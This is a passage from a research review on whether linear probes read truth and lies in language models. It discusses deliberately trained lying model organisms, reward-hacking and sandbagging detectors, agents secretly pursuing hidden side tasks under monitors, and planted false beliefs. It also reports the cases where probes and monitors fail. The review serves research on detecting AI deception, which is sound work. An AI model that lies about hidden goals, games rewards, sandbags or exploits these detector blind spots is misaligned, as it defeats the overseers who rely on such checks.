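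The reversals also depend on the model. On compliance, seven of the nine earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on Gemma 3, but only four did on Gemma 4. The probe trained on true and false chat replies scored 0.791 on persona belief in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 and 1.000 in Gemma 4. These test sets have only 200 to 400 answers in a few fixed formats, so even a slight but consistent difference in probe scores can push AUROC to 0 or 1, regardless of the probe's confidence. Still, all five linear probes tested in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, a report on a contest between lie detectors, also reversed on at least one dataset unlike their training data.

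### A probe trained against the confounders

The new probe in the last row uses ordinary logistic regression. Its training data include affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, plus questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer. In one example, the instruction is to always answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both replies, with "Yes" labelled as honest. True answers in these examples break the instruction and are very unlikely, so a probe can't substitute compliance or likelihood for truth.

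Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's perfect scores on the confounder sets aren't surprising, because they built the training data to break these correlations. The role-play results are more informative because the training data contain no roles like these. When both answers were given with the role's prompt, the AUROC was 0.976 in Llama, 0.900 in Gemma 3 and 0.988 in Gemma 4. A single direction can therefore separate true answers from in-character falsehoods fairly well, despite the earlier probes' failures.

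The improvement came from two changes. Reading the activation at the token that ends the reply, instead of at the last token of the statement, raised AUROC on separate prompts from 0.628 to 0.900 in Llama. The chat format added little there. Adding the questions with forced wrong answers to the training data raised that AUROC to about 0.98 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. So the choice of token had caused much of the trouble with roles, but correcting the reversal on compliance required new training data.

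The new probe was weakest on fictional roles. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3 when both answers followed the role's prompt. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets and 1.000 on the role-play data with separate prompts, but 0.171 when the answers shared the role's prompt. None of the three proposed confounders explains the low score. Prompts also mattered in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), where the design of the training system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes. The paper favours matching probes to particular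 kinds of deception over looking for a universal probe.

### Lies learned in training

A model that learned to lie in training may lie even when its prompt doesn't tell it to. Cooney and colleagues tested whether lie detectors still work in this situation. They used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result.

Such models make good tests only if they lie. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some apparent errors by earlier probes could therefore be labeling errors.

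They built 13 new model organisms on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each mentions its secret in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and then denies it in the answer. One type secretly assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it answers no. On questions unlike the training data, the gender models acted on the secret 60% of the time for one Qwen version and 78% for the other, which is decent evidence of a belief but well short of certainty.

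The table compares median results on these models with those on models prompted to lie. In each case, Cooney and colleagues chose the best classifier from two linear types and a small neural network. They set the thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so 0.5 is chance.

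| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained liars, the balanced accuracy of Apollo's method is close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance. The scores must have shifted relative to the threshold, as well as ranking lies above honest replies less reliably. If the scores of lies and honest replies followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold at this AUROC would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The "Did you lie?" probe, with the same AUROC, gets 0.65. Much of the difference in balanced accuracy between the two probes is therefore probably due to where the threshold falls.

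To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers put the gender secret in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned. Apollo's method still scored near chance, so it seems to fail on this kind of secret in general. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure.

A language model judge that read the chain of thought did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had kept only lies whose motive was visible in the chain of thought.

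Detecting prompted lying looks more promising, since all four detectors did better on more capable models across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Even so, Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can contribute to an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Evidence in favour of probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a later study from FAR.AI, got much better results in the same setting with probes trained on 163,016 conversations. Most end with a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. The first answer and the final reply can each be honest or deceptive, in all four combinations. The label depends on whether the final reply is false, so a suspicious first answer doesn't determine it.

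They often scored a conversation twice, once with "Yes." as the reply to the follow-up question and once with "No.", and took the difference. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as deception being the topic of the conversation, cancels out. This corrects for a shifted cluster without a separate threshold for each kind of input.

Two of their model organisms gave the same denial of a hidden goal, but one was lying and the other was honest. The researchers removed the chain of thought, so a monitor reading the transcripts would have no way to tell which was lying. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. On SHADE-Arena, where software agents secretly pursue a second task, the probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

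The strongest results come from a small transformer probe that combines activations from many layers and tokens. They show that the activations contain much more information about lying than the earlier probes extracted, but not how well a linear probe would do. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their training conversations are artificial. FAR.AI followed up in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of more realistic scenarios with agents in several domains, for training probes and testing existing ones.

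A simpler probe also did well on the related problem of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by cheating, for instance by copying a remembered solution. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a difference-of-means direction, computed from simple made-up coding examples, that accompanies this behaviour in real tasks. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the chain of thought.

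To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activates it most. One example describes computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. This is good evidence that the direction relates to cheating rather than to some quirk of the code, but weaker evidence that it tracks the model's *own* cheating, because the text describes someone else's. Apollo's probe had the same problem with text about deception. The direction's successes on real tasks are stronger evidence that it tracks the model's own reward hacking.

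### Different models and misleading truths

A detector can also learn which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (ICLR 2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, with a classifier that used text embeddings (vectors that summarise a finished text) instead of a model's activations. It caught 89% of deceptive texts when the data mixed several models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. It could also tell one model's honest texts from another's.

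This doesn't show that activation probes make the same mistake, since most of them use activations from only one model. The risk arises when researchers compare a model organism with an honest model, because fine-tuning changes activations in many ways unrelated to lying. FAR.AI's test with identical denials compares two models, but the training data for its probe didn't label one of them as the liar. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing texts from a single model and checking that a detector can't separate two honest models.

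A reply can also deceive without being false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of a court case in which a lawyer asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. That was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

Berger wrote an honest, a false and a misleading but true answer to each of 97 questions. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippopotamuses eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He trained logistic regression probes on thousands of other true and false statements and counted how often they flagged each kind of answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probe flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading truths and 23% of the honest answers. When he trained and tested it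 on statements that followed a question, it flagged 84% of the lies, 74% of the misleading truths and 7% of the honest answers.

Berger counts a flag on a misleading truth as a success because the aim is to catch deception. For a truth probe, it is a false alarm, because the statement about predators is true. The rate is probably higher in dialogue because the probe has learned something broader than falsity. A false statement is a bad answer to a question, and so is a true statement that avoids the question, so a probe that detected bad answers would flag both. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the dialogue probe flagged 82% of the misleading truths but only 65% of the lies. That probe was only 61% accurate on ordinary statements, so the difference should be interpreted cautiously.

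### Whose beliefs should a truth probe track?

When a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, a probe that scores the answer as honest might be wrong, or it might be measuring something else. Von Klinski and colleagues call it an error because a user reads the same false claim whether the model was lying, playing a role or mistaken. They therefore want a probe that compares every answer with the one the model gives by default.

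Cooney and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that a model playing a role sincerely adopts the role's beliefs for the length of the conversation. On their definition, a model lies only if it believes, in that context, the opposite of what it says. If the model has adopted those beliefs, the flat-earther's answer isn't a lie, and a probe that confidently scores it as honest is right. For this reason, they use their prompted examples mainly to compare detectors and rely on the model organisms for firmer evidence about belief.

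The default answer isn't a neutral reference point either, because it comes from a prompt for a helpful assistant. Levinstein and Herrmann's post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that even clever prompting can't reveal what a model "really thinks", because every reply depends on everything in its context. The assistant is the character developers train and users expect to meet, which is a good reason to care about its answers, but it doesn't show that those answers express the model's only real beliefs.

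Measurements suggest that truth probes only partly track a character's beliefs when a model plays a role. *When role playing do models believe what they say* compares falsehoods that people of the character's time believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they didn't. The probe's scores were consistently less suppressed for the believed falsehoods. A general tendency to score falsehoods higher during role play can't explain this difference, since both kinds are false. A separate probe trained to distinguish the two kinds had a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe wasn't simply detecting what the character would say.

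In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether the model's answers depend on this shift. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The truth probes' scores shifted to match the role, and the models called 41–89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3–6% without the role. Removing the truth directions from the activations shrank the role's effect by only 0–13%. The effect should have largely disappeared if the role worked by changing what the model represents as true along those directions.

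A probe at the position where the model answers did little better. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism. The model might store the same information along other directions that he left in place, or in a nonlinear code, which the experiment doesn't rule out because it used only linear probes. But a truth probe's score in a role-play can't be taken as the belief that produces the answer, even when the score and the answer agree closely.

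Some failures are errors whether honesty is judged by the model's beliefs or the character's. On the compliance set, "(13)" is the honest answer to 7 + 6 even if the prompt asked for square brackets, and no role in that test believes the answer is 11. The reversals there therefore can't be explained by the probe following a character's beliefs. The role-play results can be, at least in part, so the number of confident errors in them depends on whose beliefs determine the label. A probe that follows the role could reasonably be used to check whether a character in a story is sincere, but it would not protect users from false medical advice, because a "medieval physician" may score as perfectly honest while recommending bloodletting for a fever.

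## When the probe is confidently wrong, is the model wrong too?

A model can contradict the facts without playing a role, because it learned something false in training. A probe that reads such a model accurately will label the falsehood true, and anyone who checks the probe against the facts will count that as an error.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created this situation on purpose. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents from an imaginary world where the claim is true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The trained models used most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and often defended them when another model argued against them.

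The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the planted claims. For most of them, the probe labelled the false version true and the real fact false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The probe's errors about baking matched the model's behaviour.

A match like this doesn't prove that the model holds a stable belief. When the researchers skipped the training and only gave the model a persuasive system prompt, the probe made the same errors, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines training and prompting by training models to accept any fact inside a special tag in the prompt. For false statements inside the tag, a measure of whether the model internally treats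 a statement as false stayed near zero, though this measure wasn't a linear probe.

A probe with a different w can also classify the facts correctly. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained new linear probes with the planted falsehoods labelled false. On facts left out of their training, these probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones: all those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. Their success on the rest doesn't show that the model disbelieved those claims. One such probe responded partly to how "normal" a text was, and the synthetic documents used to plant the facts contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. The probe may have classified the facts correctly because it detected traces of those documents.

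### Four combinations

To interpret a confident error, we therefore need to know the model's own answer as well as the correct one. In the table, "right" and "wrong" mean factually correct and incorrect, and the model's answer is the one it gives when asked directly.

| Probe | Model | Example | What it may mean for the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Both accept that Paris is in France | It reads truth, or something that goes with truth, such as close association |
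| Right | Wrong | The model answers that the singer Sting is a police officer, but the probe favours "no" | It found information that the answer didn't use, or it learned the pattern from its own training labels |
| Wrong | Right | The model picks the correct item from a list in the prompt, but the probe picks another | Its direction, layer or token is unsuitable, or the information isn't in linear form there |
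| Wrong | Wrong | Both accept that cakes bake at 450°F | It reads a false belief, or a misleading cue affects both, or the information is missing |

Confident errors belong in the bottom two rows, assuming the dataset's labels are correct. In the third row, the network had the information somewhere, unless the model guessed. The fourth row is harder to interpret because calling the probe's output a belief assumes that the probe tracks belief. *When role playing do models believe what they say* acknowledges that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

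### When the probe and the answer disagree

The Sting example comes from *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had found that linear probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers took this as evidence that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* compares the probes' probabilities with the models' own on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early language models, and sorts the disagreements into three kinds.

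"Cognitive Dissonance" (Liu et al., 2023) describes three kinds of disagreement between a probe and a model's outputs. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, though the paper doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some inputs and the model on others.

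On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and SciQ, a set of science questions, confident contradictions were rare. The model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. For GPT-J on SciQ, averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities, with weights chosen on separate data, gave an accuracy of 90.5%. The probe alone reached 88.6% and the model alone 84.1%, so each had information that the other lacked.

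Only CREAK, a set of true and false assertions, produced many confident contradictions, along with many probe errors. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, about the same as guessing, while the probe reached 71.0%. If the answers are close to random, even a moderately good probe will often contradict them. Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed the CREAK results.

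The probes were also trained on labelled examples, whereas the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Some of what looked like hidden knowledge may therefore have come from the labels.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, ran a more demanding test on 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they kept the half of the items on which the model's probability of "Yes" was furthest from 0.5. On that half, they calculated the probe's AUROC for separating true from false claims and subtracted the AUROC of the model's probability of "Yes". A positive difference means that the probe ranks the claims better than the model's probability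 does.

| Dataset | Median gain, difference-of-means probe | Median gain, logistic regression | Share of these items the models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 39% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 26% |
| IMDB (the sentiment of film reviews) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 18% |
| BoolQ | 0.02 | 0.12 | 17% |
| Marks and Tegmark's statements | 0.03 | 0.13 | 12% |

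On TruthfulQA, the probe is often right where the model is confidently wrong. Its gains elsewhere are mostly small, which Gorbett and colleagues attribute to the models usually being right when they are confident, so the probe has little to add. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 11 other models and model versions. Their probes far outperformed output-based measures on TruthfulQA but only tied with them on standard questions.

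The medians hide large differences between models. The logistic regression gain on TruthfulQA was 0.44 for Gemma4-31B but only 0.06 for Llama-405B. Probes trained on TruthfulQA may also succeed simply by learning to recognize popular misconceptions, since its wrong answers are mostly of that kind. Consistent with this, Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset transferred poorly to others, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

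### Errors the model repeats

A model's confidence can be measured by its probability of "Yes" or by whether it gives the same answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

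Every detector tested did worse on self-consistent errors. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SciQ questions, the AUROC of a method that measures disagreement among samples fell from 0.88 to 0.46, and a probe's fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Across all the models and datasets, AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.14 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. These probes were small nonlinear neural networks, so a linear boundary didn't cause the drop.

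A model's activations may look much the same whether it has settled on a wrong answer or a right one. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the scores of a truth probe, fitted to the first turn of a dialogue and then frozen, moved with whichever answer Qwen2.5-7B kept after the user's reply. A probe that partly tracks the model's commitment to an answer would fail on the errors the model repeats.

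Tan and colleagues improved on the original probe by also giving the answer to a second model and probing that model's activations. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, and adding one on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845. The 70B model probably knows more science than Qwen, but greater knowledge is a less likely explanation for the gain from the 3B model, which may make different mistakes from Qwen's.

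Evidence from financial questions is more favourable to linear probes. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave excerpts from company filings to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked for quantities such as growth rates. An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two benchmarks, 15–23% of confident answers were wrong.

Across both benchmarks, linear probes distinguished correct confident answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single signal from the models' output. On FinQA, the probes did about as well on confident answers as on unsure ones. Their advantage was largest when the model had found the right numbers but miscalculated, or had got the sign wrong.

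Two controls make the result less impressive. A linear probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached about 0.63 on a smaller sample of all answers, using only surface features of the text. On FinQA, a probe on the activation from before the model had written anything scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident answers. There was no mistake to detect yet, so the probe probably detected something about the question, such as its difficulty. Probes also transferred badly between the two benchmarks, with scores falling by 0.07 to 0.16.

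The two studies' results may differ because the models made different kinds of errors. A FinQA prompt contains the numbers that the model needs, so a wrong answer usually means that it misused available information. With SciQ and trivia questions, the model may have learned the wrong fact, in which case a probe would have no correct answer to find. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different probes and compared different groups of answers.

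### Errors that different models share

If a probe's errors were mostly accidents of its own w, probes on different models would rarely make the same ones. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on pairs of models. Suppose that two probes accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

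If two probes each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 8.8%.

The measured figures are close to this example. When the researchers matched how often each method accepted a claim, two difference-of-means probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims on average, while the two models' answers both accepted 13.3%. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25).

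Training both probes on the same examples could have produced some of the correlation. But when the researchers trained them on separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by only 0.04 for logistic regression and barely changed for difference-of-means probes. Most of the shared error must therefore come from something else, such as popular misconceptions, difficult facts or misleading wording. The correlation doesn't show which of these is responsible. If it is misconceptions, the models are wrong too, but misleading wording might affect only the probes.

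A probe's logical consistency doesn't show whether the model is wrong either. A probe that labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true is wrong about one of them, but it can also label only the second as true, which is consistent and wrong about both. On three of the datasets, this kind of reversal accounted for 23–73% of the errors that two probes shared. These reversals don't necessarily reflect false beliefs in the model, because Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistency whatever the model believes.

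### Correct information in wrong answers

The clearest evidence that a linear probe can be right when the model is wrong comes from an artificial task. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) wrote prompts that paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens, and asked for the action paired with one of the nouns. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so the probe couldn't have learned the answer from its training labels, as it might have in the Sting example.

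The researchers tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, 14 of which made enough errors to analyse. On the prompts that a model got wrong, the probe recovered the correct action with a median accuracy of 0.29. Random guessing would give 0.125 among the eight actions in the prompt, or 0.04 among all 25 possible actions. The highest accuracy was 0.65, for OPT-1.3B. When the researchers kept the list fixed and asked about a different noun, the probe's prediction usually changed to match in most models, so the probe wasn't just picking the last action in the list.

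So models sometimes answer wrongly even when the correct answer is linearly decodable. But with a median of 0.29, the probe was also wrong on about 71% of the prompts that a typical model got wrong. These probe errors may not all be confident ones, and the model could still represent the correct pairing in another layer or nonlinearly.

The probe's confidence alone poorly predicted whether the model had answered correctly. Its AUROC was only 0.003 higher than that of the model's own confidence. A probe can be confident because it has identified the correct action, even when the model outputs a different one. Making the probe's confidence negative whenever the probe and the model disagreed raised this difference to 0.079.

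Ravulapalli and colleagues also found cases where the probe was wrong and the model was right. In a related version of the task, they pushed the activation towards the probe's choice whenever it differed from the model's answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average, which is good evidence that the models can use this information. But the push also made 3–36% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the model. They pushed only when the probe and the model disagreed, so the probe must have been wrong on every one of those prompts.

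### Failures during reasoning

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave to hard mathematics problems. They restarted the model from various points in each solution and counted how often it then reached the correct answer.

They called a failure a capability gap if the success rate was at most 10% at every point, including the start. It was a near miss if restarts from the last point tested could still succeed more than 10% of the time. The third type, a PIT, begins with a reasonable chance of success but passes a step after which the rate never again exceeds 10%. A sign error that the model never corrects would be an example.

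The probe was a transformer that read activations from successive steps, so it wasn't linear. It predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 and was well calibrated overall. But on the 8-billion-parameter model, it assigned 81% of PITs and 47% of near misses a probability of at least 0.5 of being correct. A cutoff of 0.5 is too low to count all of these as confident errors.

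The kinds of failure that a probe misses depend partly on how it was trained, as well as on what the model represents. The first probe gave a PIT a higher score than a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe on the same activations, trained on success rates from the restarts, did so 40% of the time. This reversal casts doubt on the conclusion that the model carries on after a decisive mistake as if nothing had happened, and that the first probe's scores reflect this. The probes differed in design as well as labels, so the labels may not be the whole reason for the reversal.

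A probe can also detect a mistake in the reasoning without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained linear probes to tell the corrupted versions from clean ones. AUROC exceeded 0.98 in all five model variants they tested. When they used the same probes to predict which planted errors would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53.

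The two results are compatible because they compare different groups. Detection compares corrupted problems with clean ones, while predicting failure compares corrupted problems with each other. If the probe gives every corrupted problem a logit of 4 and every clean one −4, it detects corruption perfectly but can't distinguish a problem where the model recovers from one where the error spreads, because both have a logit of 4. If the model ignores the planted error and reaches the correct answer by recalculating from the original question, the probe is still right about the corrupted step, but scoring it against the final answer would count that detection as a confident error.

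The models' low accuracy limits what the failure result can show. In standard mode, they solved 23–31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Few of the planted errors may have turned a right answer into a wrong one, which would make each AUROC imprecise, although all five were close to chance. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues had the models redo the corrupted step. The share of problems on which the probe raised an alarm fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve, so the state the probe detects probably doesn't directly cause the wrong answers.

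## Which properties are encoded in ways a linear probe misses?

A network can encode a property in a form that no weighted sum of an activation's entries can extract. Every linear probe for that property then fails, however many training examples it has, although a nonlinear probe may succeed. The clearest examples come from small networks and simple properties. Claims that a property is encoded this way are easy to get wrong, and the best-known one turned out to depend on which labels the probes had to predict.

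### The Othello board

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on a board of 64 squares. Each move places a disc on an empty square and flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves from 20 million games of random play. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no board or rules, yet just 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this accuracy, because when the researchers removed every game that began on a particular one of the four possible opening squares and retrained the network, the error rate on all games was still only 0.02%.

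They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% they achieved on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. When they edited the activations until the nonlinear probe predicted a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. The network evidently used a representation of the board to predict moves, and that representation seemed to be nonlinear.

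In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white. On the same network, this raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of the best nonlinear probe for colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported a similar accuracy of 99.5% with linear probes for "mine" and "yours".

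A little algebra explains the difference. Let k be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let q be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Then

k = qm

Suppose the network stores m along a direction u. On Black's turns q is 1, so k = m, and a colour probe trained only on those turns will point along u. Say its logit is z = 4m.

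| Disc | Player about to move | m | Logit | Probability of "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| White | Black | −1 | −4 | 0.02 |
| Black | White | −1 | −4 | 0.02 |
| White | White | +1 | 4 | 0.98 |

The probe classifies every disc correctly on Black's turns. White's turns form a reversed cluster, where the probe is wrong about every disc with 98% confidence and its AUROC is 0.

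Training the probe on both players' turns doesn't help. Black and white discs then each lie at u half the time and at −u the other half. Both averages are zero, so a difference-of-means probe has no direction. For logistic regression, any weight on u that improves predictions on Black's turns worsens them equally on White's. It also doesn't help if the network stores q along another direction, because colour is then an XOR of two features, like the truth of negated city statements.

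Empty squares don't have this problem, which probably explains the 75% accuracy. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 75% of the time.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda trained a separate colour probe on each player's turns. Each probe was nearly perfect on the turns of the player it was trained on. It also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he flipped its output, though less well on corner squares. The two probes' directions were almost exact opposites.

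Li and colleagues correctly found that a linear probe can't decode disc colour from Othello-GPT, but the network may still represent the board linearly. Nanda suspects that their nonlinear probe computed colour by combining two linear features, whose turn it was and whether the disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Comparing the network with an untrained one couldn't have revealed this, because an untrained network has no "mine" feature to combine. Editing activations through the nonlinear probe couldn't settle the question either, because linear edits worked about as well. The nonlinear probe's edits cut the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves from 2.72 to 0.12, and adding the linear directions for "mine" and "yours" cut it to 0.10.

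Sometimes there is no fact about whether an encoding is linear or nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, which is more convenient for calculating gravity.

The Othello case also shows how a reversed cluster can look like a mixed one. Over all turns together, the probe in the table would have an AUROC of 0.5, as though the activations held no information about colour. Splitting the same test by player gives an AUROC of 1 for one player and 0 for the other.

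### Days on a circle

Some properties don't fit along a single direction, even after the obvious relabellings. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once. They grouped similar directions and looked for structures they couldn't split into simpler independent parts. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

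Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use circular representations of the days of the week to calculate. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", they solved 31 and 29 of 49 problems, respectively. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle, with the rest of the activation set to its average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but solved only 8 of the problems, so having the circle isn't enough to solve them reliably.

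A linear method can read a position on a circle if it has two outputs. Engels and colleagues number the days of the week α = 0 to 6 and train a linear map to predict cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), which together give the angle. They call the representation linear because it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

A yes/no probe is more limited. If θ is the angle, its logit within the plane of the circle always has the form

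z = R cos(θ − φ) + b

where R, φ and b depend on the probe. A straight boundary crosses a circle at most twice, so the days on the "yes" side must be consecutive. "Is it Monday?" and "Is it the weekend?" are therefore linearly decodable, but "Is it Monday or Thursday?" isn't. There are 128 ways to label seven days yes or no, and a linear probe in this plane can get 44 of them right. For "Monday or Thursday", the best it can do is get one whole day wrong, for example by accepting Monday and rejecting every Thursday.

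That limit holds only if the network stores the day nowhere outside the plane. A full activation has thousands of other dimensions, so a real probe might get the Monday-or-Thursday question right by using other information, such as the identity of the word.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation towards Monday, as if the circle were continuous. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states, with nothing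 meaningful between them.

Uncertainty about the day moved the activation towards the centre. The test sentences, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varied in how strongly they favoured one day. When the two days were equally likely, activations stayed close to one day's spoke, but their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence was definite.

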